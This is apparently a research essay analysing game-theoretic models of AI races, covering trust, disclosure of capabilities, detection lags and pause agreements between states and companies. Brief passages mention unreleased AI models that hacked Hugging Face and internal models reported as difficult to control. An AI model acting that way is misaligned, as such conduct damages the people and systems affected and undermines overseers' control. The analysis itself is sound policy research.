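The spread of racing depends on there being sides at every level of reluctance. If 10% of sides always raced and all the others had a cost of 5, the others would lose 1.1 by holding back and 4.1 by racing, so they would hold back, as in Kydd's model. The spread also depends on how much a side loses by holding back alone. If that loss is 6 instead of 11, sides with a cost above 6 hold back even against a rival that is certain to race, and the spread stops when 20% of sides are racing. Early warning that a rival is racing would be one way to reduce that loss.

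All of this doubt is about rivals' intentions rather than their capabilities, so publishing test scores would not reduce it.

Talking might keep distrust from spreading, although nothing stops a side from lying. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each side announces that it is a "hawk" or a "dove" before choosing whether to race. The most aggressive sides say "dove" to put their rival off guard, and peaceful sides say it too. Fairly tough sides mainly want to do whatever their rival does, so they say "hawk" to learn what to expect. If both say "hawk", each knows that the other is not one of the most aggressive, and both hold back. If only one does, both race. If both say "dove", each knows that the other is either peaceful or very aggressive. Because neither is fairly tough, distrust no longer spreads step by step, and peaceful sides hold back.

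In their example where 1% of sides always race, talk can raise the chance of mutual restraint from zero to about 58%. With 10%, the equations have no solution, so this kind of exchange cannot work. Even when it can work, it may fail, because everyone ignoring the messages is also an equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk is useless because everyone would race anyway.

Amodei's public call for pacing is talk of this kind. Both a peaceful developer and an aggressive one could have reason to make it, so it cannot prove good intentions. But in Baliga and Sjöström's model, such statements can help peaceful rivals hold back.

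### Who makes the argument about AI

Rendall and colleagues make the fullest recent version of this argument, about the United States and China. They argue that the prospect of one country using superintelligence to take over the world could set off an intense security dilemma and an arms race. They do not think China is clearly racing to superintelligence, at least in public, but fear that it "may feel compelled to do so" if the idea of a race takes hold. American officials have given China reasons to believe there is a race. In 2024 a congressional commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI, wins.

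Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also wrote the later paper with a third author, call this a potential self-fulfilling prophecy, because a country that races convinces its rival that racing is necessary and mutual restraint is impossible. They argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in cutting-edge AI, talent still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers were giving away many advanced models.

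Secrecy is only one cause of the misperception these arguments describe. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors", with much of the lobbying coming from the technology industry. If public evidence has not corrected that story, more disclosure might not either. However, Rendall and colleagues compare the lobbyists with groups in past rivalries that had privileged access to information and an interest in exaggerating foreign threats. Such groups have less influence when everyone can check their claims. Rendall and colleagues also expect racing to encourage secrecy, which could make exaggerated fears harder to disprove.

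Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that racing is not worthwhile by revising the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. At first, racing alone has a payoff of 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They then lower mutual racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring dominance.

But these changes are too small to make restraint safe under uncertainty. Racing alone now has the same payoff as mutual restraint, so a side loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back and gains 1 if its rival races. Even a 1% chance that the rival will race would make racing the better choice. For rivals who cannot see each other to hold back, racing alone has to be worse than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation would bring further benefits, which could be enough to meet this condition.

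The heads of AI companies talk about rival countries more often than rival companies. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, both Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, say that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones do. OpenAI has also cited competition with China in arguing against some AI regulations.

Companies are in a security dilemma with each other too, but it is probably milder. Jervis argued that states able to survive being cheated can wait and see what others do. A company that falls behind is not conquered, and a rich one with many products can wait more easily than one whose investors expect it to lead. Companies also learn about each other when staff change jobs.

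Rendall and colleagues warn that market competition, like an arms race, could encourage developers to loosen restraints. But companies would feel that pressure even if they knew exactly how much progress their rivals had made, because customers prefer better products, so openness would help only with the part of the race that comes from suspicion.

### When planning for the worst is prudent

Someone who favours racing can accept the logic of the security dilemma and still argue that planning for the worst is sensible when falling behind is irreversible. Jervis himself observed that a hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he trusts his companions to keep hunting the stag.

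In the stag hunt above, suppose that holding back alone means permanent subjection and has a payoff of −20 instead of 0. A side should then hold back only if it is at least 96% sure that its rival will too, so even a small chance that the rival will race is reason enough to race. Supporters of a crash programme to build the American hydrogen bomb reasoned this way, while their opponents thought the United States could survive being overtaken.

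Rough information is of little use to a side this frightened. If satellite images raised its confidence from 60% to 90%, it would still race. Partial disclosure may therefore be least effective between the most fearful rivals.

However, a prudent side has to consider that racing can also have irreversible results. If mutual racing would probably end in a disaster as bad as subjection, its payoff should also be −20, which makes holding back better at any level of trust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, although they leave this out of their payoffs.

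Not everyone would weigh the two dangers this way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is lagging behind a rival. Two governments with the same view of what a rival was doing could still disagree about which danger was worse.

Some advocates of racing say that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and could later give up part of it to spend more time on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not start a war to prevent that lead and that an American government would want to use it for safety.

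### When a clear view confirms the fear

Sometimes a suspicious side is right. Jervis thought that Britain in the 1930s was too ready to see Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of British beliefs about how the First World War had started. Baliga and Sjöström quote Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, boasting in 1940 that Germany had hidden its real goals from its enemies while it armed. A clear view of German plans would rightly have alarmed Britain.

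In the original stag hunt, seeing a rival's choice makes a side less likely to race only if the side was too suspicious to hold back without seeing it. Suppose the rival has already chosen, and the side's estimate of how likely the rival is to hold back is accurate. A side with 60% trust always races if it can't see the choice, but holds back 60% of the time if it can. A side with 70% trust always holds back if it can't see the choice, but races 30% of the time if it can. Seeing the choice raises the side's average payoff in both cases, from 2.6 to 3.2 at 60% trust and from 2.8 to 3.4 at 70%.

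The same disclosures could therefore calm one country and alarm the other. Many American officials already believe they are in a race with China. If Rendall and colleagues are right about China's conduct, a clear view of it should reassure these officials, and discovering a hidden Chinese programme would mostly confirm what they already assume. Disclosure is more likely to alarm Chinese leaders who are not yet racing. A clear view of the United States would show them that companies there have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, which might persuade them to start racing.

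## The case that it depends on how close the rivals are and how much a lead counts

A leader who learns that its rival is far behind has less reason to hurry, while one who learns that the race is nearly tied has more. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model both reactions in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They conclude that openness is safer than secrecy except in very decisive races, where a small lead in performance almost guarantees victory. Recalculating the model reproduces both reactions but leaves the conclusion about openness much less certain.

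### A race that luck can decide

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the rules of Armstrong and colleagues' race, with two states as the competitors. Capabilities still range from 0 to *μ*, and a state's performance, *k*, is its capability minus its safety level. Enmity is now written *η*.

In the older model the state with the higher performance always wins. Here, state *i* beats state *j* with probability

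1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*ᵢ − *k*ⱼ)))

This is a logistic function, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 each rival is equally likely to win, and as *m* grows without limit the model approaches the older one.

| Decisiveness *m* | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.5 | Lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 62% | 73% |
| 2 | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 6 | 65% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 73% | 99% | almost 100% |

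A state gains exactly one point of performance by dropping all its precautions, so the last column gives its chance of winning if it does this against an equally capable rival that keeps all of its own. The column makes *m* easier to think about because it shows how much recklessness improves a state's chances.

### What rivals do when they can see the gap

Suppose each state knows both states' capabilities, and the leader wins with probability *P*. If the leader cuts its safety slightly, it wins a little more often but adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when the leader's safety is (1 − *η*) times the follower's safety, plus 1/(*m*(1 − *P*)). The follower's safety is (1 − *η*) times the leader's, plus 1/(*mP*). Neither safety level can exceed 1.

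When the two states are equally capable, both choose a safety level of 2/(*ηm*). With an enmity *η* of 0.9, they take every precaution if *m* is at most about 2.2. Their safety falls to 0.37 at *m* = 6 and 0.22 at *m* = 10, whereas tied teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose no safety. The next table uses the same formulas to show how a capability gap changes their choices when *m* = 6 and *η* = 0.9.

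| Capability gap | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 50% | 63% |
| 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 80% | 25% |
| 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 90% | 7% |

The race is therefore very dangerous when states discover they are tied and fairly safe when they discover a wide gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a wide gap helps partly because a state that knows it is far behind will stop cutting corners. In this example, though, the follower becomes slightly less careful as the gap widens. The risk still falls, because the leader becomes more careful and the follower seldom wins.

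Whether a distant follower gives up the race depends on enmity. If enmity were 0.3 and the leader still had a 90% chance of winning, the follower's safety would be 0.89 instead of 0.29, because it would lose little if the leader won. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related study of risky technology races, finds that a moderately hostile follower will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, and neither will a follower that is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a dynamic model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Telling bitter rivals that they are far apart may therefore not make them safer.

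### What secrecy changes

When capabilities are private, a state cannot see the gap between itself and its rival, so it has to choose one safety level for every rival it might face. A moderately capable state is more careful than if it knew it was tied with its rival, and less careful than if it knew it had a big lead. Weak states cut the most corners on safety, as in the older model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the three cases for *μ* = 1.44 and *η* = 0.9. In their figure, the disaster risk is higher under private information than under public information when *m* is below about 6, and lower when *m* is above that. The risk disappears in all three cases as *m* approaches zero, because a state gains almost nothing by cutting corners in a race that luck decides.

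They attribute the crossover to how quickly states respond when the race becomes less decisive. When two states know they are level, a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by *m*/4 times the size of the cut. If *m* halves, so does the reward for cutting corners, and both states quickly become more careful. Under private information, a state expects some gap between itself and its rival, so when *m* is high, a modest fall in it barely changes the state's chance of winning, and the state cuts almost as many corners as before. A weak state also can't rule out that its rival is just as weak, so it never learns that the race is hopeless.

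Emery-Xu and colleagues also prove that, as in the older model, the no-information case is never riskier than the private-information case. A state that does not know its own strength is as likely to be ahead as behind, so it cannot tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only endanger a victory it would have had anyway.

### Checking the crossover

Private and public information are about equally risky in the most decisive race. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas apply exactly as *m* grows without limit, and for *μ* = 1.44 and *η* = 0.9 they give a disaster risk of 49.47% under private information and 49.48% under public information, compared with 20% under no information. The advantage of private over public information above *m* = 6 must therefore shrink again and disappear as the race becomes perfectly decisive.

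Emery-Xu and colleagues also print a condition for when public information is riskier in a perfectly decisive race, and it appears to contain an error. The condition is

*μ* > ((*η* + 1)³ + *η*²) / (3*η*)

When *μ* is at least 1 + *η*, the risk is (1 + *η*)²/(3*μ*²) under private information and (3*ημ* − *η*²)/(3*μ*²) under public information. Public information is therefore riskier when *μ* is greater than ((*η* + 1)² + *η*²)/(3*η*). The printed version of this threshold mistakenly cubes *η* + 1 instead of squaring it. At an enmity (*η*) of 0.5, the corrected threshold is 1.67, which matches the value at which Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give equal risks, while the printed threshold is 2.42. The misprint therefore understates the range of races in which secrecy reduces risk. Neither version applies to the values in the figure, where *μ* is smaller than 1 + *η*.

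A more serious problem for the crossover is that the published formula for private information seems to be exact only when *m* is unlimited. As *μ* shrinks towards zero, states become equally capable and have nothing left to hide, so all three cases should produce the same safety level. With an enmity of 1, the no-information and public formulas both give 2/*m*, but the private formula gives only about 1.39/*m*, which understates how careful states would be.

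The private-information case can instead be solved numerically by finding the safety level at which no state would gain from changing its own. The results below use *μ* = 1.44 and *η* = 0.9 and are approximate except in the last row.

| Decisiveness *m* | No information | Private, published formula | Private, solved numerically | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 23% | 31% |
| 6 | 5% | 43% | 34% | 44% |
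| Unlimited | 20% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

The published formula reproduces the crossover, with public information safer at *m* = 4 and very slightly riskier at *m* = 6. In the numerical solution, private information is safer at both values. If the numerical solution is right, the crossover near *m* = 6 comes from the formula, and in this example public information does not become safer when the race becomes less decisive.

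The calculations undermine the general advice to reveal capabilities whenever a race is not very decisive. They do not show that secrecy is always safer. In a perfectly decisive race, where Armstrong and colleagues' formulas are exact, openness is safer when *μ* and enmity are both 0.5. The results for states that can see the gap also still hold, because the formulas for public information are sound.

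In a plain-language summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest that even moderate uncertainty about the path to a technology is enough to stop rivals who know they are close from racing to the bottom. That seems too optimistic for bitter rivals. Under the public-information formula, tied states with an enmity of 0.9 take every precaution only if *m* is below about 2.2, and at *m* = 6 they have given up most of their safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also caution in the summary against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

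### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In the basic model, only the winner's safety matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this by letting the winner's precautions count for a share *γ* of overall safety and the loser's for the rest. Setting *γ* = 1 gives the basic model, and at *γ* = 0.5 both states' precautions count equally.

Spreading responsibility in this way makes the race more dangerous in all three information cases. A state's care also protects its rival's victory, which it values less than its own, so it takes less care. Weaker states tend to lose the race and to be less careful, and their carelessness now adds to the risk. A weak state with low enmity does have a reason to be careful even if it expects to lose, but in the simulations this effect is too small to make the race safer.

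The increase can be large. When two states are tied and know it, with *m* = 6 and *η* = 0.9, lowering *γ* from 1 to 0.5 reduces safety from 0.37 to 0.20 and raises the disaster risk from 63% to 80%. In a perfectly decisive race with no information, the risk rises from 20% to 56%. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that even fairly low enmity can make the race extremely dangerous when both states' precautions count about equally or when the race is very decisive.

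AI is probably closer to this version than to the basic one. The unreleased models that hacked Hugging Face did damage even though their developer had not won the race, and any company with a capable enough system could have a similar accident. A large lead is then less reassuring, because the leader's caution does not prevent accidents at a careless follower. In their summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to share what they know about safety.

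### How close and how decisive is the AI race?

To apply the model to AI, one would need to know the capability gap between rivals and how much a lead affects who wins. Both depend on how far precautions set a developer back in the race, because one point of capability in the model helps a developer as much as dropping all safety work. A three-month lead could therefore be a narrow gap or a wide one.

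Suppose the leader is three months ahead and would win 95% of the time if both sides were equally careful. If taking every precaution delays a developer by six months, a three-month lead is a gap of 0.5, and *m* is 6. With an enmity of 0.9 and public information, the disaster risk is then about 46%. If taking every precaution delays a developer by only one month, the same lead is a gap of 3, and *m* is 1. Both developers then take every precaution, and there is no risk. Knowing how many months separate the two companies and how often a lead of that size wins is therefore not enough to tell these races apart.

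Changes at the top of public rankings have the same limitation. When a new release moves one company ahead of another on Epoch AI's tests, the gap may be tiny, or it may be large in a race where luck matters a lot. The win rate depends on *m* multiplied by the performance gap, so we can't tell from it which is the case. Knowing the gap could be very dangerous in the first case but might matter little in the second.

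Even the ranking of the leading companies is uncertain. Microsoft's base-model score suggests they are close, but it leaves out post-training and any stronger unreleased models. Two companies with nearly equal products could have very unequal systems in their labs, or the reverse.

In the 2022 draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager expect the race to be highly decisive if developers can reach transformative AI by running known methods on more chips and data. The company with slightly more chips and data would then be likely to win, especially if powerful abilities appeared suddenly at a certain scale. If developers instead have to search through many possible methods, a weaker company might find the right one first.

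Recent evidence is mixed on how decisive a lead in chips is. The long improvement in OpenAI's log-perplexity scores fits the view that it is decisive. But OpenAI's gains from post-training, and Microsoft's claim to have matched OpenAI with far less compute, suggest that a lead in chips is not very decisive, although a lead in know-how might be.

Automated AI research is the main reason to think a small lead could soon become decisive. A company whose systems can do AI research could use them to build better systems, which would then do the research faster. But if a rival reaches the same point three months later and speeds up in the same way, the rival may stay three months behind. The gap in their capabilities would grow, but the lead would be decisive only if the leader could do something in those three months that its rival could not undo. A rival that can steal the leader's methods, as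 some scholars expect governments to do, might end up less than three months behind.

People often mistake claims about how much is at stake in AI for claims about decisiveness, but a race with an enormous prize can still depend mostly on luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin's prediction that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. That prediction is about how bad it would be to lose, which the model represents through enmity.

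Developers act on how decisive they believe the race is, and they may be wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness, *m*, is hard to quantify, but suggest that people who expect quick, predictable progress probably believe it is high. In 2023 they warned that hype could add needless risk, and gave excitement about language models as an example, because experts then thought human-level AI was decades away. That example is less convincing now that OpenAI's models have begun to settle long-standing open problems in mathematics. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' reasoning, developers probably believe the race is more decisive than they did in 2023, whether or not they are right.

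Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state might also cut corners because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive, even if it does not believe this itself. Their formulas leave this out, since they assume that both sides know *m*.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures, and say this happened in the race for the atomic bomb. They therefore favour openness in the early, uncertain stages and secrecy near the end. Even if they were right about when to switch, developers would struggle to follow this advice because they don't know how close they are to the end. Rivals would also remember much of what they had already learned. A company that suddenly stopped publishing might even convince them that the final stage had begun.

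## The case that hidden progress makes mutual restraint unworkable

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that it was very hard to have "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". If both men meant what they said, each of their companies would hold back once it was sure the others would too, as in the stag hunt.

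In two 2026 papers, the economists Fudenberg and Koh study whether such companies would manage to stop. The firms in these papers watch each other over time, unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race. *Racing to Ruin*, from July, is about firms that can stop for good, and the September paper is about firms that can slow to a safe speed and start again. In both, restraint is usually harder to sustain when a firm learns late what its rival is doing.

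### Stopping when the rival may not notice

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology at the same fixed speed until each stops permanently. A firm's profits grow with its own technology and shrink as its rival's improves. A disaster can end both firms' profits forever, but only while at least one firm is still advancing.

When the danger is low compared with the profits from advancing, a firm continues whatever its rival does, so seeing the rival makes no difference. When the danger is high enough, each firm would stop if the other did. If each also sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where a firm advancing alone would stop, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will stop too.

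This reasoning is weaker when a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay. The model assumes that the firm learns of it at a random time, at rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. During the delay, the firm that has stopped loses business to a rival that is pulling ahead, and it still faces the disaster the rival might cause.

Whether stopping first is worthwhile depends on four rates. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*, the disaster hazard is *λ*, and firms discount future profits at rate *r*. Stopping first is better than racing forever only if ω is above

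ω̄ = *rα* / (*λ* − *α* + *β*)

In the paper's example, *r* = 0.1, *λ* = 1, *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.25, so ω̄ is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15, which corresponds to an average lag of 15 time units. In multiples of a firm's current profit per time unit, racing forever is worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − *α* + *β*), or 1.18, and stopping at the same moment as the rival is worth 1/*r*, or 10. The values of stopping before or after the rival depend on the lag.

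| Average detection lag | Stopping first | Racing on until it notices that the rival has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.07 | 2.31 |
| 15 | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3.24 | 5.45 |
| 0.2 | 8.03 | 9.11 |

A lag of 15 time units is very long in this example, because a disaster happens after one unit of racing on average. The rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of noticing the stop before a disaster. Stopping first still breaks even because safety is worth so much more than racing.

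The threshold is stricter when the technology is less dangerous and the firms are less patient. If *λ* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.4, ω̄ rises to about 0.57, an average lag of 1.75 time units, which is about as long as a disaster would take to arrive. This example also meets the paper's condition that *r* must exceed *α* − *β*, which the paper's own example breaks, but the formulas work in both cases.

When the detection lag exceeds the threshold, racing forever is one possible equilibrium. If each firm expects the other to race until it sees its rival stop, neither gains by stopping first, and a disaster is certain to happen eventually. Stopping now is also an equilibrium, even with a lag of 20, because each firm does best by stopping now if it expects the other to do the same. Slow detection therefore removes the guarantee that the race will end but doesn't force firms to race, and the outcome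 depends on what they expect of each other.

When detection is faster than the threshold, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, but not necessarily immediately. Each firm has a reason to hold out because the second to stop does better. With a lag of 2, the table shows that the second firm gets 5.45 and the first gets 3.24. With a lag of 0.2, the difference is only about 1, but each moment of joint delay hurts both firms as much as before, so they have little reason to wait. *Racing to Ruin* proves that, once detection is fast enough, the average distance that firms go beyond the safe stopping point shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

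### When a rival might never stop

So far, each firm has been sure that the other would stop in the right circumstances. *Racing to Ruin* then supposes that each firm might be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. The paper calls this type "crazy", but a developer convinced it must win would behave the same way. Trust is the odds that a rival is willing to stop, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that it is willing.

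If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that continues until the disaster. If trust is in a middle range, two willing firms can stop together at once, but they can also race forever because neither would risk stopping first. If trust is high, stopping first is worthwhile, and the upper limit on the chance that two willing firms race forever falls with the square of the odds.

At some levels of trust, faster detection first makes restraint impossible and then makes it possible again. In the paper's example with odds of 0.09, each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Two willing firms can stop together if the detection rate ω is below about 0.43, meaning an average detection lag of more than 2.3. When ω is between 0.43 and 1.79, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. When ω is above 1.79, a lag of less than about 0.56, one firm can stop and let the other follow.

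Faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Suppose the two firms are supposed to stop together today, and one considers racing on until it sees that the other has stopped. If the rival is the type that never stops, waiting is worth 1.18 to the firm and stopping alone is worth 0.74, so waiting gains it 0.44. Weighted by the 92% chance of facing such a rival, the gain is 0.40. If the rival is willing to stop and has done so as planned, the waiting firm loses part of the value of immediate safety.

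| Average lag | Expected loss from waiting for proof | Expected gain from stopping first, if the rival is willing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.10 | Both can stop together |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | Both race |
| 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.49 | One can stop first |

Each of these figures needs to be above 0.40 to support that kind of restraint. At a lag of 3.3, the firms would lose too much by waiting for proof, so they stop together. At a lag of 1, each prefers to wait for the other to stop, so neither does. At a lag of 0.33, a willing rival would respond so quickly that a firm can risk stopping first. Even then, two willing firms could still race forever up to about 66% of the time. At even odds and the same lag, that limit is about 0.5%.

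In this example, faster detection can make restraint impossible only when each firm gives the other a 7% to 12% chance of being willing to stop. Firms that distrustful have little hope of an agreement anyway. But in the less dangerous example, with *λ* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.4, the same formulas give a range of 62% to 75%. If each firm there thinks the other is two-thirds likely to be willing, they can stop together when the lag is longer than about 2.3 time units, and one can stop first when it is shorter than 0.9. Between those lags, they always race. So a small improvement in monitoring could leave rivals who only partly trust each other worse off.

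Even instant detection cannot fully replace trust, because a firm that can see what its rival has done must still guess what the rival will do after the firm stops. In the paper's example, if the probability that a rival is willing to stop is below about 0.049, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, however quickly each firm can detect that the other has stopped.

### Slowing down to a safe speed

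In the September model, only capability above the safety threshold is dangerous. Two firms that are both at the threshold can therefore pace, developing at the threshold's speed *g* with no risk, or race and move increasingly far above it.

Pacing costs each firm some profit growth. If both firms race, their profits grow faster than under pacing by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If the hazard is lower than this, the firms would rather race together than pace together, and pacing cannot last. If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing is so dangerous that a firm gains by slowing down for a while even when its rival always races. Between these two values, both racing and pacing are equilibria. (When the hazard varies with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

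In one example from the middle range, the leader is on the safety threshold and the follower is slightly behind. If the leader slows down until the follower catches up, and the follower then paces too, both are safe permanently. But against a follower that will race whatever happens, slowing down is worth 0.3396 per unit of initial profit to the leader, and racing immediately is worth 0.3448. So the leader races, but only because it expects the follower to race.

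The last part of the paper models hidden progress by adding a deployment lag *L*. A firm's internal capability becomes visible, and starts to earn money and create risk, only after this lag. A firm can sustain pacing by keeping to speed *g* as long as everything it sees is consistent with its rival pacing, and racing forever otherwise. A rival that secretly develops at full speed has *L* units of time before the other firm can react. By then it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps even when the other firm starts to race.

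Their Proposition 4 distinguishes three cases.

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), pacing is impossible at any lag.
- If the hazard is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium only if *L* is no longer than a limit, *L*\*.
- If the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is possible at every lag.

Racing together is also a possible outcome at every lag. Prompt visibility allows firms to pace but does not make them do so.

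A worked case shows how long the lag can be. Suppose the hazard is a flat 0.2 above the threshold, *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.3, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3. The two limits on the hazard are then 0.1 and 0.25, so the lag matters. Pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) = 5. Cheating has a value of

*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−*aL*))/*a* + e^(−*aL*)/*b*

where *a* = *r* − *α* + *βg* + *λ* = 0.15 and *b* = *r* − *α* + *β* + *λ* = 0.3. The first term is what the cheat earns while its rival is still pacing, and the second is what it earns after the rival has noticed and started to race. With these numbers, *B*(*L*) = 6.67 − 3.33e^(−0.15*L*). If the rival notices immediately, cheating is worth only 3.33. Cheating reaches 5, the value of pacing, when *L* is ln 2/0.15, or about 4.6 time units. If the lag is any longer, pacing collapses.

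The limit changes a lot with the hazard.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None |
| 0.12 | 0.7 |
| 0.15 | 1.8 |
| 0.20 | 4.6 |
| 0.24 | 11.5 |
| 0.25 or more | Any |

If the time unit is a year, keeping models internal for six months could prevent pacing only when the hazard is between 0.10 and about 0.115. This narrow band suggests that the danger of the technology matters more than the lag. But the band depends on how quickly profits respond to capability. If every rate in the example, including the hazard, were four times as high, the 4.6 years would become just over one. AI companies may be closer to that case, because their fortunes can change within months.

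The calculation also assumes that both firms start on the threshold. If they are level with each other but already a distance *D* above it, they have to pause and remain in danger until safety research catches up. With the same numbers, pausing is worth 2 + 3e^(−*D*) and racing is worth 3.33, so pausing is better only if *D* is below about 0.81, which corresponds to a pause of about 1.6 years. Firms further above the threshold would race even if they could see everything about each other. Nobody has measured *D* for today's developers, but reports that their strongest internal models are difficult to control suggest that it may already be positive.

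Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

### Seeing conduct and seeing position

This conclusion seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information can make a race more dangerous, especially for teams that learn they are level. The firms in the September model know from the start that they are level, yet they can still pace.

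The two results are compatible because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn only each other's position, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model learn about each other's conduct and can respond to it. A firm that knows its rival will respond has less to gain from speeding up.

Even when firms can respond to each other, it matters which one is ahead. Pacing requires the leader to let its rival catch up, and the leader may prefer to race for a while first. But neither of the 2026 papers models firms that are unsure of their rival's initial capability, so they cannot show what happens when a disclosure reveals both good conduct and an unexpectedly small gap.

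In the September model, a firm can work out how its rival has behaved from the rival's capability, because both firms start with equal capability and only speed changes it. AI developers can't do this so easily, because better training methods can raise scores without extra compute. If a company's scores jumped during an agreed slowdown, its rivals could not tell whether it had cheated or found a better method.

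Such mistakes would do lasting damage under the strategy that sustains pacing, since a firm that sees evidence of cheating races forever. In both papers, this evidence arrives late but is never wrong. If it were unreliable, firms would either punish innocent rivals or have to tolerate some suspicious progress, which a cheat could exploit. Scores alone are therefore a weaker basis for restraint than they are in the models. Direct evidence of conduct, such as whether a rival has started a large training run, would be better.

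### Rivals who are not alike

Both papers assume two identical firms, but countries and companies differ in how much compute they have and how much they learn from each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause when one is six months behind. The follower gets about 81% of its early progress by absorbing the leader's ideas. Because the leader has stopped, the follower has fewer ideas left to absorb as it catches up, so it would need 12 months of secret work to close the gap.

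The leader is safe only if it can detect cheating and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. The follower needs less time to catch up as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips. With compute doubling every six months, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months if it started cheating a year into the pause, and in 5.7 months if it started two years in. Inspectors who took ten months to find a secret programme would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

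Gan then calculates how much monitoring the countries need. In his example, each country gets 2.5 from a pause that both keep, 3.2 from cheating without being caught, and 1.0 from an open race. A follower that needs 12 months to catch up can be deterred by a roughly 32% chance of being caught, because it would lose so much if caught. But neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the pause. As the follower's catch-up time shrinks, the cost of monitoring rises, and after 18.9 months it exceeds that limit. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, well short of the five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a research group.

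Rivals have less time to react when they are more similar. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country in the example would pay for that much, so the pause would fail from the start.

These dates are only illustrative, because Gan chose the countries' payoffs himself, without evidence. His model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In his simulation, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause would fall behind a rival that cheated but still be the first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts. If only reaching that level first matters, the leader has much less to fear from a secret advance. The mechanism seems more robust than the numbers. Any pause that lets chips accumulate makes a secret restart more rewarding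 over time, so a detection lag that is acceptable at the start may become too long.

### More rivals, unknown danger and other motives

The AI race has more than two participants. When stops are immediately visible, the reasoning in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it and stop too. The reasoning probably extends less well when trust is incomplete. If a firm has four rivals and thinks each is 70% likely to be willing to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all four are willing is 24%.

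*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a companion paper by Gan about competing companies, also finds that more companies make restraint harder. A company will accept a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least 5.0% when there are two companies, 8.3% when there are three, and 10.6% when there are four. In the three-company case, if one company cuts its research to the level that would be best for the industry, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% of their compute to 35%. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three made the same cut. The companies in this model set their research level once, so the model does not show how they would react to seeing each other cheat.

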